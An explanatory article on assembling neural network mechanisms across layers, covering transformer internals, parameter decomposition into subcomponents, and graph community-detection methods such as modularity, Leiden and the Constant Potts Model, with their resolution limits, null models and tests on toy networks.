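# Clustering and community detection for assembling neural network mechanisms across layers

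## Why parts found layer by layer still need to be put together

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internals to work out how it computes its outputs. Engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes the algorithm that training produces, which is encoded in the network's millions to trillions of weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: split the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, then test the proposal.

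Researchers usually split a network into parts one layer, or even one weight matrix, at a time. But most of the mechanisms they hope to find, meaning sets of parts that together carry out one computation, cross those boundaries. Even a successful split therefore leaves thousands of parts and no record of which ones work together. Clustering and community detection seem well suited to reassembling them. Clustering sorts items into groups by some measure of similarity, while community detection looks in a graph for groups of nodes that are more strongly connected to one another than to the rest. Whether these methods succeed depends heavily on what the parts are and what would count as a correct group.

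### Inside a transformer

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by one or more weight matrices and applies a simple non-linear function. The weight matrices are grids of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input, while the intermediate lists, called activations, change with the input.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and ends by assigning a probability to every possible next token. At each token position runs the residual stream, a running sum of everything the layers have produced so far. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

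r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of layer i's attention block and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the output of its MLP block. Layers only ever add to the sum, so a later layer can use what any earlier layer wrote, adjacent or not. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* supplies some evidence that models exploit this: *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports attention heads that communicate over ranges spanning many layers.

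Attention moves information between token positions. Its query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a position draws on, and its value and output matrices determine what gets moved. Each attention layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. One matrix expands the vector, a non-linear function acts on each entry, and another matrix projects the result back down. The entries of the expanded vector are the MLP neurons.

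Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so single neurons are no longer the obvious candidates for parts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer with n dimensions represents many more than n things by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. If things 1 and 2 are both present, a measurement along direction 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 is interference from thing 2. This interference is tolerable as long as few things are present at once. Superposition definitely occurs in toy networks. For large models it has strong support but remains a hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the field's core hypotheses.

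### Neurons, features and subcomponents

Three kinds of part recur in the research on grouping. Neurons are the easiest to obtain, because they come with the model and need no extra training. They also work better than their reputation suggests. Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, making the set about as compact as one built from learned features.

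A feature is a direction in a network's activations, usually learned by a sparse dictionary method, that responds to one recognisable thing. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of these directions at one place in the network and rebuilds each activation vector from a handful of them. A per-layer transcoder learns to predict one MLP's output from its input, using a wide layer in which only a few features are active at once. Both methods therefore cover only a single place or layer. Cross-layer transcoders span several layers but have a grouping problem of their own. Some transcoder features closely match a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and found that such features account for around half of feature activity in late layers.

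Features describe what a network represents at some point. They don't directly describe the weights that did the computing. Parameter decomposition goes after the weights themselves, and its unit is the subcomponent, a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. In Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), the starting point is to write each weight matrix W as a sum of outer products:

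W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Applied to an activation vector x, an outer product uvᵀ measures how much of the direction v is present in x and adds that much of the direction u to the output. The number of these pieces, n, can exceed the rank of the weight matrix being decomposed, which lets the method separate computations that the network holds in superposition.

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. SPD chooses among them by assuming that a network uses only a small share of its machinery on any given input. For each subcomponent and each input, a small trained function outputs a causal importance g between 0 and 1, a score for how far the network needs that subcomponent there. The procedure then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, computes an ablation mask

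mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ

and runs the network with every piece uᵢvᵢᵀ multiplied by its mask mᵢ. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays whole. If g is 0, the mask can land anywhere from 0 to 1, so the piece may vanish, shrink or stay. At g = 0.95 the procedure can shave off at most five per cent. Training pulls in two directions: the masked network must reproduce the original output, and a penalty pushes every g towards 0. High scores should survive only where the network really uses the piece.

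Training removes unimportant pieces by random amounts because, if it always removed them completely, it could settle on pieces that happen to give the right answers without resembling the network's own calculation. Random masks give every combination of partial removals some chance of being tested. A successor method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), searches for the most damaging combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with two pieces that push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output a lot, so both count as important under the paper's stricter criterion.

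VPD found just under 10,000 live subcomponents in the 24 matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 205 of them at an average token position. However, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that VPD's subcomponents are uninterpretable on larger models.

### What the lists leave out

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that searches directly for components spanning the whole network rather than a single matrix. Its motivating example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The neurons involved may be scattered over several layers, yet one direction in the space of all the network's weights could hold the fact. This is an attractive definition of a mechanism, but each component is a full set of weights and takes up as much memory as the network itself.

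The 24 matrices of the four-layer model hold about 28 million weights, so one whole-network component takes about 28 million numbers, and 10,000 components would take 280 billion. A rank-one piece of one of the model's 768-by-3,072 MLP matrices takes 3,840 numbers, roughly seven thousand times fewer than a whole-network component. But you can't tell from one piece alone whether it belongs with a piece in another matrix.

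In an invented example, a three-layer model has learned to close brackets. Part A, in the MLP of layer 1, detects an opening bracket and writes an "open bracket" direction into the residual stream at that token. Part B, in the attention value matrix of layer 2, carries the direction forward to later tokens. Part C, in the MLP of layer 3, reads it and raises the probability of a closing bracket. Decomposing this model matrix by matrix puts A, B and C in three separate lists, and nothing in those lists connects them, even if all three are well labeled. A model with 10,000 live parts has about 167 billion possible triples, too many to find this one by browsing.

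The mechanism is messier in a real model. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how their VPD-decomposed model assigned probability 0.547 to a closing angle bracket after the text "< u , v". After pruning, 158 subcomponents remained, and attention in all three of the later layers carried information forward from the opening bracket. Removing two subcomponents, one in the MLP of each of the last two layers, cut the probability to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing delimiters, so it apparently still had the information that a delimiter was open, but not which kind.

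The SPD paper left grouping to future work. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy models with known mechanisms, where it is easy to see which subcomponents go together, and noted that other networks would need an explicit clustering algorithm. The VPD paper supplies one based on description length but rarely uses it in its analyses, because single subcomponents were usually interpretable without it. That is a fair reason to postpone grouping, but the problem remains, because A, B and C can each make perfect sense while the bracket mechanism goes unnoticed.

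### What a group might mean

Assembling the parts is therefore a grouping problem, where each group should be one mechanism. But "belongs with" has at least three meanings, and they group the parts differently even in the toy case.

Two parts may belong together if the network uses them on the same inputs. Coactivation measures how often, or how strongly, two parts are active (or causally important) on the same inputs. The result depends on whether an input is a whole prompt or a single token. Over whole prompts, A, B and C coactivate. Counted token by token, A acts at the opening bracket and C several tokens later, so they may never coactivate. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the VPD clustering algorithm can miss such connections because it only uses correlations at the same token position. Coactivation can also group parts that compute different things. For example, parts that close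 brackets and parts that predict Greek letters will both be active on mathematical text.

Parts can also belong together because one feeds another, as A feeds B and B feeds C. The usual measure of this is attribution, an estimate of how much one part influenced a later part or the output. In the VPD study, it is the product of three numbers: how sensitive the later part is to the earlier one (a gradient that excludes routes through other subcomponents), how active the earlier part is, and its causal importance. This captures a chain such as A–B–C well, but it has trouble with parts that several mechanisms share. One key subcomponent in layer 3 of the real model appears in both the bracket graph and the graph for predicting "her" after "The princess lost", because it belongs to a general routine that moves information from the previous token. An algorithm that puts every part in exactly one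 group will misplace this subcomponent whether it assigns it to brackets or to pronouns.

The remaining reading is redundancy. If the toy model also had a part D in layer 3 that did the same job as C, D would still produce the closing bracket after C was removed. Both parts draw on B, but neither feeds the other, and if D only becomes active when C fails, they don't coactivate either. Anyone explaining the model would want to know that C and D are substitutes, and only removing them together reveals this. The SPD paper cites work on self-repair, in which a network still computes an output after losing a part it normally uses.

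A graph-partitioning algorithm finds groups using whichever relation the researcher chooses. A group found through coactivation is evidence only about coactivation until a further test connects it to something else.

### Testing a proposed group

Most such tests use ablation, which means removing a part or setting it to a fixed value and seeing what changes. Setting activations to zero is simplest, but it can push a network into states that never occur in ordinary use. Arora and colleagues therefore mainly set each removed part to its average value over a dataset.

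For a language model the change shows up as a shift in next-token probabilities, and KL divergence measures its size. If P is the original distribution and Q the distribution after ablation, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t)/Q(t)]

summed over all tokens t. It is zero when the two agree exactly. If the intact model gives 0.8 to a closing bracket and 0.2 to a comma, and ablation swaps those figures, the divergence is about 0.83 (with natural logarithms). Accuracy registers only whether the top answer changed, whereas KL divergence also picks up smaller shifts. On the other hand, a single KL figure doesn't reveal which tokens moved.

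A group is necessary if removing it changes the output. Removing almost anything does some damage, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares each removal with the removal of a random set of the same size and mix of part types. A group that does clearly more damage than the random set may still not be specific to the task. In that study, removing the attention heads and MLP blocks important for one task lowered accuracy about as much as removing the set for a different task. Those parts were necessary for nearly everything, so they are poor candidates for a task-specific mechanism. Redundancy causes the opposite error. If D can take over when C is removed, C looks unnecessary even though the model normally relies on it.

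A group is sufficient if keeping it while removing the rest preserves the output, but the result can depend on how the rest is removed. For the princess sentence, Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that by themselves raised the probability of "her" from the full model's 0.586 to 0.895. But when an adversary could choose which of the other subcomponents to leave partly switched on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six can produce the answer when the others are off, but they can't counteract the competing computations that the full network also runs. A larger set of 150 subcomponents did much better under the same kind of attack, at 0.443. Claims of sufficiency in the wider literature mostly rest on the easier test, without an adversary.

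None of these tests checks a whole grouping against a correct answer. Where a correct answer exists, the standard score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of parts belongs together, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose A, B and C close brackets, three other parts choose pronouns, and an algorithm wrongly puts C with the pronoun parts. The algorithm's grouping still agrees with the correct one on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67 per cent, but the ARI is only 0.32. One misplaced part lowers the score this much because there are so few parts. ARI can also compare two runs of the same algorithm, though two runs may agree and both be wrong. Researchers can use it to measure correctness only in networks whose mechanisms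 they already know, which for now are small.

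## Methods for partitioning a graph and their proven limits

An ablation test needs a proposed group of parts. Most algorithms that propose groups take a weighted graph as input, so a researcher first has to represent the parts as a graph. Each part becomes a node, and the weight of the edge between two nodes measures how closely the two parts are related. Choosing how to measure this takes most of the scientific judgement.

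Connection weights are the easiest edge values to obtain. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats every neuron of a small image classifier as a node and sets the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers to the absolute value of the weight connecting them. Building this graph takes no data, but the graph doesn't show which inputs a connection is used for, and taking absolute values removes the difference between a weight of 2 and a weight of −2.

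Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, compare this with a graph built from activations, where the edge weight between two neurons is the squared Spearman correlation of their activations across a validation set. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it detects any relationship that steadily rises or falls. Squaring removes the sign, so two neurons that take turns being active get the same strong edge as two that are always active together.

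Raw coactivation counts are biased toward parts that are active often. Suppose part A is active on 10,000 of a million prompts and part B on 20,000. Even if they are unrelated, they will coincide on about 200 prompts. Two unrelated parts that are each active on 300,000 prompts will coincide on about 90,000, so a raw count makes them look much more closely related. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) count how often two neurons are both among the most influential on a prompt, and use a z-score as the edge weight. The z-score measures how far the count exceeds what the neurons' separate frequencies would produce by chance. If A and B coincide on 340 prompts instead of 200, they are about ten standard deviations above chance.

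### Normalised cut and spectral clustering

A small graph can show how the main objectives work. It consists of two triangles, one with nodes 1, 2 and 3 and the other with nodes 4, 5 and 6, joined by a single edge between nodes 3 and 4. All seven edges have weight 1, and the obvious place to split the graph is at the bridge between the triangles.

The normalised cut puts a number on that split. For clusters X₁ to Xₖ it is

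Ncut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges leaving cluster i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), adds up the degrees of the cluster's nodes, and a node's degree is the total weight of its edges. Each triangle has one edge leaving it and a volume of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the normalised cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.29. Moving node 3 to the wrong side raises it to 0.7. Without the division by volume, the cheapest cut in a large graph would often just snip off one weakly attached node.

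Researchers can't use the normalised cut to choose the number of clusters, because putting every node in one cluster always gives a perfect score of 0. They have to fix the number in advance. Hod and colleagues, for example, use 16 clusters for their smaller networks and 32 for the largest.

Trying every possible split is impractical for all but tiny graphs, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem. It first gives each node a position in space such that strongly connected nodes lie close together. The positions come from the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), where A is the matrix of edge weights and D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. The algorithm computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and uses each node's entries in them as its coordinates. It then divides the nodes into clusters with k-means, which groups points around k centres.

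For the two triangles and k = 2, the first eigenvector is constant, so it cannot separate the nodes. The second, with eigenvalue 0.205, places nodes 1 to 6 at 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1 and −1. The two bridge nodes are nearer the middle than the others, but the widest gap is still between them, and k-means splits the graph there. On larger graphs, the method is not guaranteed to find the best possible cut.

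### Modularity, Louvain and Leiden

The modularity score Q doesn't need k. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as

Q = Σ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²]

where L is the number of edges in the graph, lₛ the number inside group s, and dₛ the total degree of the group's nodes. The first term is the share of edges that fall inside the group. The second is the share that would fall there by chance under a null model, usually the configuration model. To picture this model, cut every edge in half and rejoin the halves at random, so that each node keeps its degree but gets new partners.

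Each triangle holds 3 of the 7 edges and half of the total degree, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.357. Putting every node in a single group gives Q = 0. In a weighted graph, sums of edge weights replace the edge counts. Since Q can compare partitions with different numbers of groups, maximising it also determines the number of groups.

Louvain and Leiden are the two heuristics most often used to maximise Q in practice. Louvain starts with every node in its own group, which gives the two-triangle graph a Q of −0.173. It then visits the nodes in random order and moves each one to whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most. Suppose node 1 comes first. Joining node 2 would add 0.102 to Q and joining node 3 only 0.082, so it joins node 2. Moving node 3 into that pair would then add 0.163, while joining it with node 4 across the bridge would add only 0.051. Once both triangles have formed and no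 single move raises Q, Louvain collapses each group into one node and repeats the process on the smaller graph. Merging the triangles would lower Q by 0.357, so the algorithm stops.

Louvain's moves are greedy and their order is random, so two runs on a large graph can give different answers. Louvain can also return a group whose members aren't all connected, because a node that once linked them has moved to another group. Traag, Waltman and van Eck introduced Leiden in 2019 to fix this. It adds a refinement step that can break a group into well-connected pieces before collapsing the graph.

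### The resolution limit

The L in Q's formula is the number of edges in the whole graph, so whether two groups should merge depends partly on edges far from them. Fortunato and Barthélemy show the effect with a ring of cliques, which are groups in which every node connects to every other. In a ring of 30 five-node cliques, each linked to the next by a single edge, there are 300 edges inside the cliques and 30 between them. If every clique is its own group, the share of edges inside groups is 300/330, or 0.909. The expected share under the null model is 1/30, or 0.033, so Q is 0.876.

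Merging neighbouring cliques in pairs puts fifteen of the linking edges inside groups. This raises the first term by 0.045 and the expected share by only 0.033, so Q rises to 0.888. Maximising Q therefore fails to separate the cliques, even though they are the most densely connected groups possible. For five-node cliques, the correct partition has a higher Q than the merged pairs only if the ring has fewer than 22 cliques. It therefore scores higher in a ring of 20 but not in a ring of 30, even though each clique has exactly the same neighbours in both.

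More generally, two groups joined by one edge, each with one further edge to the rest of the graph, will merge if both have fewer than about √(L/2) internal edges. In an invented example, a graph of 10,000 parts with 20 unweighted edges each has 100,000 edges, so the limit is about 224 internal edges. A clique of 21 parts has only 210, so two mechanisms that are each a clique of this size could merge if a single edge joins them. A three-part mechanism like the bracket example is far below the limit.

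*Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) gives a short proof that the best partition never splits a connected component, meaning a piece of the graph with no edges to the rest, if the component has fewer than √(2L) edges. This holds whatever the component's internal structure. Splitting a component with e edges into k parts cuts at least k − 1 edges, so the share of edges inside groups falls by at least (k − 1)/L. The expected share falls by at most ((k − 1)/k)(e/L)², which is always the smaller drop when e is below √(2L). The best partition can also be fragile. Two groups joined by one edge, and otherwise isolated, stay together below this limit, but deleting that edge separates them in every optimal partition, even though it changes Q by less than 2/L.

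The effect is large in real networks too. Fortunato and Barthélemy maximised Q on the gene-regulation network of yeast and found 9 groups. When they maximised Q again within each group, they found 57 subgroups in total, all of which also met Q's built-in definition of a community. The same procedure divided an electronic circuit into 11 groups and then 70. Re-splitting every group this way is useful but not entirely reliable, because it ignores the edges between the original groups. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) describes a method that builds a hierarchy instead. In all three runs on a ring of 24 five-node cliques, the first level of the hierarchy merged cliques and the second separated them correctly.

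### What the Constant Potts Model repairs

A simpler adjustment is to multiply the expected term in Q by a resolution parameter γ. On the ring of 30 cliques, separate cliques score better than merged pairs when γ is above 30/22, or about 1.36. A ring of 300 cliques needs a γ above 13.6, so raising γ moves the limit without removing it. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues (2007), in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, knew of no principle for choosing γ in advance. They also doubted that a single γ for the whole graph could find all its communities when their sizes vary widely.

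Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, drop the random null model and compare the graph with a constant. Their Constant Potts Model looks for the partition that minimises

H = −Σ (e_c − γn_c²)

where n_c is the number of nodes in community c and e_c is twice the number of edges inside it. Here γ acts as a density threshold. Two groups should stay apart if the share of possible edges between them that actually exist is below γ. Between the two triangles, one of nine possible edges exists, so any γ between 1/9 and 1 returns the triangles. A lower value merges everything, and a higher one leaves each node on its own. For five-node cliques in a ring the threshold is 1/25, or 0.04, whether the ring has 30 cliques or three million.

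Traag and colleagues prove a more general property. If any subset of the groups in an optimal partition is cut out of the graph and partitioned on its own, the same groups are still optimal. They propose this property as the definition of "resolution-limit-free", and Q doesn't have it. The definition is weaker than its name suggests. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out that a method that returns every connected component as one cluster also satisfies it, and would return the whole ring as a single community.

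The Constant Potts Model still requires the user to choose γ. It performed very well in Traag and colleagues' tests on artificial networks of 1,000 and 10,000 nodes, but they had calculated γ from the known groups, as the midpoint between the density inside groups and the density between them. The results were much worse when they set γ to the average density of the graph. Modularity, with its γ also chosen using the known groups, did about as well as the Constant Potts Model with the midpoint γ, and better once the groups became hard to tell apart.

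Nobody knows the correct partition for a language model, so researchers commonly look for a range of the resolution parameter γ over which the partition stays the same, or check whether it survives repeated runs and small changes to the graph. These checks test stability, and a stable partition can still be wrong. Using a single γ also assumes that mechanisms are about equally dense, so a value that separates small, dense groups may break up a large, sparse one. Partly for this reason, Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden at several values of γ and pooled the results. Their edges are weighted by z-scores, so their γ is a threshold on the average z-score per pair of neurons.

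### High scores without communities

Random graphs can have a high Q, so a high Q doesn't show that a graph has communities. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) gives the example of a random graph with 200 nodes, where each pair has a 2 per cent chance of an edge and each node has about four edges on average. If you divide the nodes into seven equal groups at random, each group will contain about 8 edges. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some division usually has about 36 edges in each group. That division has a Q of about 0.49, and the paper's closed-form estimate of the maximum is 0.54.

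This modularity (Q) is well above the 0.3 to 0.4 that Fortunato and Barthélemy give as the usual sign of real modules, so pure noise would meet this threshold. They also warn that Q means little without a random graph for comparison.

Guimerà and colleagues predicted heuristically that the maximum Q of a large random graph falls with the average degree to the power −2/3. McDiarmid and Skerman report that the proved rate is slower, with a power of −1/2. A large random graph with an average degree of one or less has a maximum Q close to 1. Researchers often delete weak edges from coactivation graphs to make them manageable, and the more edges they delete, the higher the Q that noise alone can produce.

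A fair test compares the best Q an algorithm finds on the graph with the best Q it finds on a randomised version of the graph. Comparing the algorithm's partition with a random partition of the same graph is likely to produce a false positive, because McDiarmid and Skerman show that assigning nodes to groups at random gives an expected Q below zero on any graph. Even passing the fair test doesn't identify a single best partition, and work on metabolic networks has found many different partitions with nearly the same Q.

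### What would count as the right answer

When researchers don't know the true groups, they often check a partition against metadata, the labels that nodes already have. In a language model, these labels might be descriptions of features, and the check might be whether all the features labeled "month names" land in one group. A failed check is hard to interpret, as Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) explain in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*. The algorithm may have performed badly, the labels may be irrelevant to the graph, the labels may describe a different aspect of the graph from the one the algorithm found, or the graph may contain no communities.

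Peel and colleagues' main example is Zachary's karate club, a network of social ties among 34 members of a club that later split into two factions. Researchers routinely treat the factions as the correct answer. Peel and colleagues fitted a stochastic block model, a statistical model in which the probability of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. The best-fitting division separated leaders from followers. A version of the model that allows for differences in node degree came closer to the factions. Both divisions describe something real about the club, and if Zachary had recorded the club's officers instead of its factions, the plain model would have looked better.

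*Community detection in networks* (2014) compared the communities found by popular algorithms with metadata groups in a collection of real networks, and questioned whether a graph's structure is enough to recover those groups.

Peel and colleagues also prove that a network's edges can't determine a unique correct partition, because processes that start from different groups can generate the same network. By their no-free-lunch theorem, every algorithm is equally accurate when averaged over all possible pairings of a network with a correct partition.

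Peixoto (2021) objects in *No free lunch in community detection?* that this average is dominated by random networks paired with unrelated partitions, where no method could recover the partition from the edges. When the groups are related to the edges, some algorithms do better than others. Peel and colleagues agree that one method can be best for a restricted class of problems, so the disagreement is mostly about what the theorem implies in practice. Peixoto seems right that the theorem gives no reason to treat all algorithms as equally good. However, the objection doesn't affect the uniqueness result. If two groupings explain the edges equally well, further analysis of the graph won't help choose between them. Ablating parts of the neural network might, though this wasn't possible for the karate club.

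### The case for statistical inference

Peixoto's own recommendation is to treat grouping as an inference problem. In *Inferring, explaining, and compressing* (2021), the starting point is a model of how a partition b would generate a network A. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each partition once the network is known:

P(b|A) = P(A|b)P(b) / P(A)

The most probable partition is also the one that gives the shortest description of the network. The description lists the groups, then the edges given the groups. Adding groups shortens the list of edges but lengthens the list of groups. In a large random graph, extra groups add more to the description than they save, so the method returns a single group where maximising Q would return several.

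A simple code shows the trade-off. It lists each node's group, then the number of edges within and between groups, and finally which edges they are. Two five-node cliques joined by one edge take about 27 bits as two groups and about 47 bits as one, so the split has strong support. The two triangles take about 17 bits either way, so a slightly different code could change which description is shorter. Their Q of 0.357 looks good, but six nodes are too few to rule out chance.

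Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Different approaches to community detection* that the choice of method should depend on why someone wants communities. An engineer dividing a circuit between chips wants few wires to cross between them, and doesn't need to infer how the circuit came to have its structure. But a researcher who has labeled the groups as mechanisms would have to withdraw the labels if the edges turned out to be random. There is therefore a stronger case in principle for using the inferential approach to assemble mechanisms.

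A block model groups nodes with similar patterns of connection, even if no edges connect them to each other. In a layered network, the most obvious such group is a layer, so in practice a general block model may only recover the layers that the engineers chose.

The evidence on performance is also indirect, because it comes from predicting missing edges rather than finding mechanisms. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) compared 16 methods, and by Peixoto's account the inferential ones usually did better at this prediction task. The distinction between the two camps is also less sharp than it looks. In *Implicit models, latent compression, intrinsic biases, and cheap lunches in community detection*, Peixoto and Kirkley (2022) treat objectives such as Q as implicit statistical models, so both kinds of method can be compared by description length.

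### Null models for layers and correlations

The configuration model allows an edge between any two nodes. In a graph of connection weights, only neurons in adjacent layers can connect, so most pairs can't have an edge. In a hypothetical network with four equally wide layers, suppose every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer with the same weight. The neurons in each layer are interchangeable, so there are no mechanisms to find. But the configuration model places five ninths of the expected weight on pairs that the architecture rules out, which makes the permitted connections look unusually strong. Putting layers 1 and 2 in one group and layers 3 and 4 in another gives a modularity of Q = 2 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 0.167. In a 12-layer version, four groups of three consecutive layers score 0.475, even though the groups reflect only depth.

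Barber proposed a correction in 2007 for bipartite graphs, in which the nodes form two sides and edges only run between them. The expected weight between two nodes is the product of their degrees divided by L if they are on opposite sides, and zero if they are on the same side. Applying this rule to each pair of adjacent layers gives the featureless network a score of 0 for every grouping, as it should. A similar adjustment to the Constant Potts Model would apply the penalty γ only to pairs that can connect. Traag and colleagues name graphs with several such sides as one of the few cases where the penalty can vary between pairs without bringing back the resolution limit.

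In a transformer, the residual stream lets an attribution graph link a part to parts in any later layer, so a null model that only permits edges between adjacent layers would also be wrong. At a single token position, parts of the same weight matrix still can't feed one another, and neither can parts of matrices that work in parallel, such as one layer's query and key matrices.

Shuffling weights is often easier than deriving a formula for a null model. The normalised cut has no null model built in, so *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* compares the trained network with 320 shuffled versions, each made by randomly rearranging the entries within each layer's weight matrix and then clustered. The shuffling destroys any grouping but preserves the layers and the distribution of weights in each.

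Correlation graphs do have edges within layers, but correlations constrain one another. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.28. Rewiring the edges independently would produce combinations of correlations that no data could have.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2015) took their null model from random matrix theory. If you record N unrelated signals at T moments, nearly all the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix should lie between (1 − √(N/T))² and (1 + √(N/T))². For 1,000 network parts recorded over 10,000 tokens, this range is 0.47 to 1.73. They treat eigenvalues inside this range as noise. They also remove any factor that moves all the signals together, such as the movement of the whole market in stock prices, and look for groups in what remains.

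Applying this formula to a language model takes some care, because it assumes independent observations and neighbouring tokens aren't independent. It also describes ordinary correlations, so it doesn't apply directly to the squared correlations that Hod and colleagues use. A more practical null model might shift each part's record of activity along the text by a different random amount. This would preserve each part's own pattern over time but remove its timing relative to the others.

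Coactivation counts also need a suitable null model. A prompt with 50 active parts adds an edge between every pair of them, 1,225 in total, so cliques appear even if parts are active at random. *Modularity of random intersection graphs* (2025) analyses Q for graphs in which nodes draw attributes at random and two nodes share an edge if they have an attribute in common. With parts as the nodes and prompts as the attributes, this is a more realistic baseline than a graph whose edges appear independently.

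### Parts that belong to several groups

Normalised cut, modularity and the Constant Potts Model, in the forms above, all assign each node to exactly one group, so they cannot place a shared part, such as the subcomponent in both the bracket and the "her" graphs, in every group it belongs to. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They pool partitions from several resolutions, which lets their final groups overlap to some extent, but each partition still assigns every node to only one group.

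The problem appears in a graph of two triangles that share a node, which has five nodes and six edges. The best disjoint partition has a modularity Q of only 0.111, and the score is the same whichever triangle gets the shared node. Which triangle the node joins may depend only on the order in which Louvain visits the nodes.

Several methods allow a node to be in more than one group. Clique percolation, which Palla and colleagues introduced in 2005, builds communities out of overlapping cliques. In its triangle version, two triangles belong to the same community if they share an edge. In a graph made of two triangles that share only a node, each triangle is its own community and the shared node is in both. A graph that only connects adjacent layers contains no triangles, so this version would find nothing in a plain graph of connection weights.

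Ahn, Bagrow and Lehmann (2010) cluster the edges instead. Each edge goes into one group, and a node belongs to every group that contains one of its edges. This seems to suit attribution graphs, where a shared part might receive information from one place but pass it to different mechanisms. Airoldi and colleagues (2008) introduced mixed-membership block models, which give every node a set of proportions, so the shared node could belong half to each triangle.

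An algorithm that allows groups to overlap has more freedom and can fit more noise, so a proper null model becomes more important. Comparing overlapping groupings also requires a different measure, because the adjusted Rand index assumes that each part is in exactly one group. One option is the omega index, which checks whether two groupings put each pair of parts together the same number of times.

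## Tests on small networks whose mechanisms are known

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) needs a known correct grouping, so researchers calculate it on toy networks trained on tasks simple enough to work out which parts should belong to the same mechanism. In the podcast episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey, who helped develop parameter decomposition, said that a toy can have a correct decomposition "because you made it that way". Sharkey wasn't sure that it is the only correct one, since it may just be the shortest and simplest of several equivalent descriptions. In a footnote to the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that for anything larger than a toy, you first have to accept that such mechanisms exist.

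### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

Most of the tests use versions of one small network, a residual MLP. Its input is a list of 100 numbers between −1 and 1, with only a few non-zero at a time. For each number x, the network must output x + ReLU(x). The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0, so 0.75 should become 1.5, while −0.75 should stay the same. The residual stream can carry x to the output, so the MLP only has to compute ReLU(x). But the MLP has only 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each input, so the trained network spreads each function over several neurons and uses each neuron for several functions.

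In the two-layer version, each of two MLPs has 25 neurons, and the functions are spread over both layers. The SPD paper reports that the input matrix of each MLP split into 100 subcomponents, one per function, so the subcomponent for input 42 in layer 1 belongs with the one for input 42 in layer 2. The two output matrices split into 50 subcomponents between them. All 50 were causally important whichever input was on, so Bushnaq and colleagues treated them as one large component spanning both layers. On this reading, the correct grouping is 100 pairs and a block of 50. A three-layer version with 102 functions gave a similar result, although the results for both the two-layer and three-layer versions varied with the random seed.

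Even here, the correct answer wasn't obvious in advance. The network is trained to compute 100 functions, but the task doesn't determine how the output matrices produce them, and Bushnaq and colleagues initially thought there might be 100 separate output mechanisms. Braun and colleagues had reported that result for the one-layer network using attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the whole-network method that preceded SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues now think it came from a badly chosen setting. SPD can make a similar error, splitting the output matrix into roughly one piece per function, if its penalty on causal importance is too strong. If the penalty is too weak, several input subcomponents respond to the same function.

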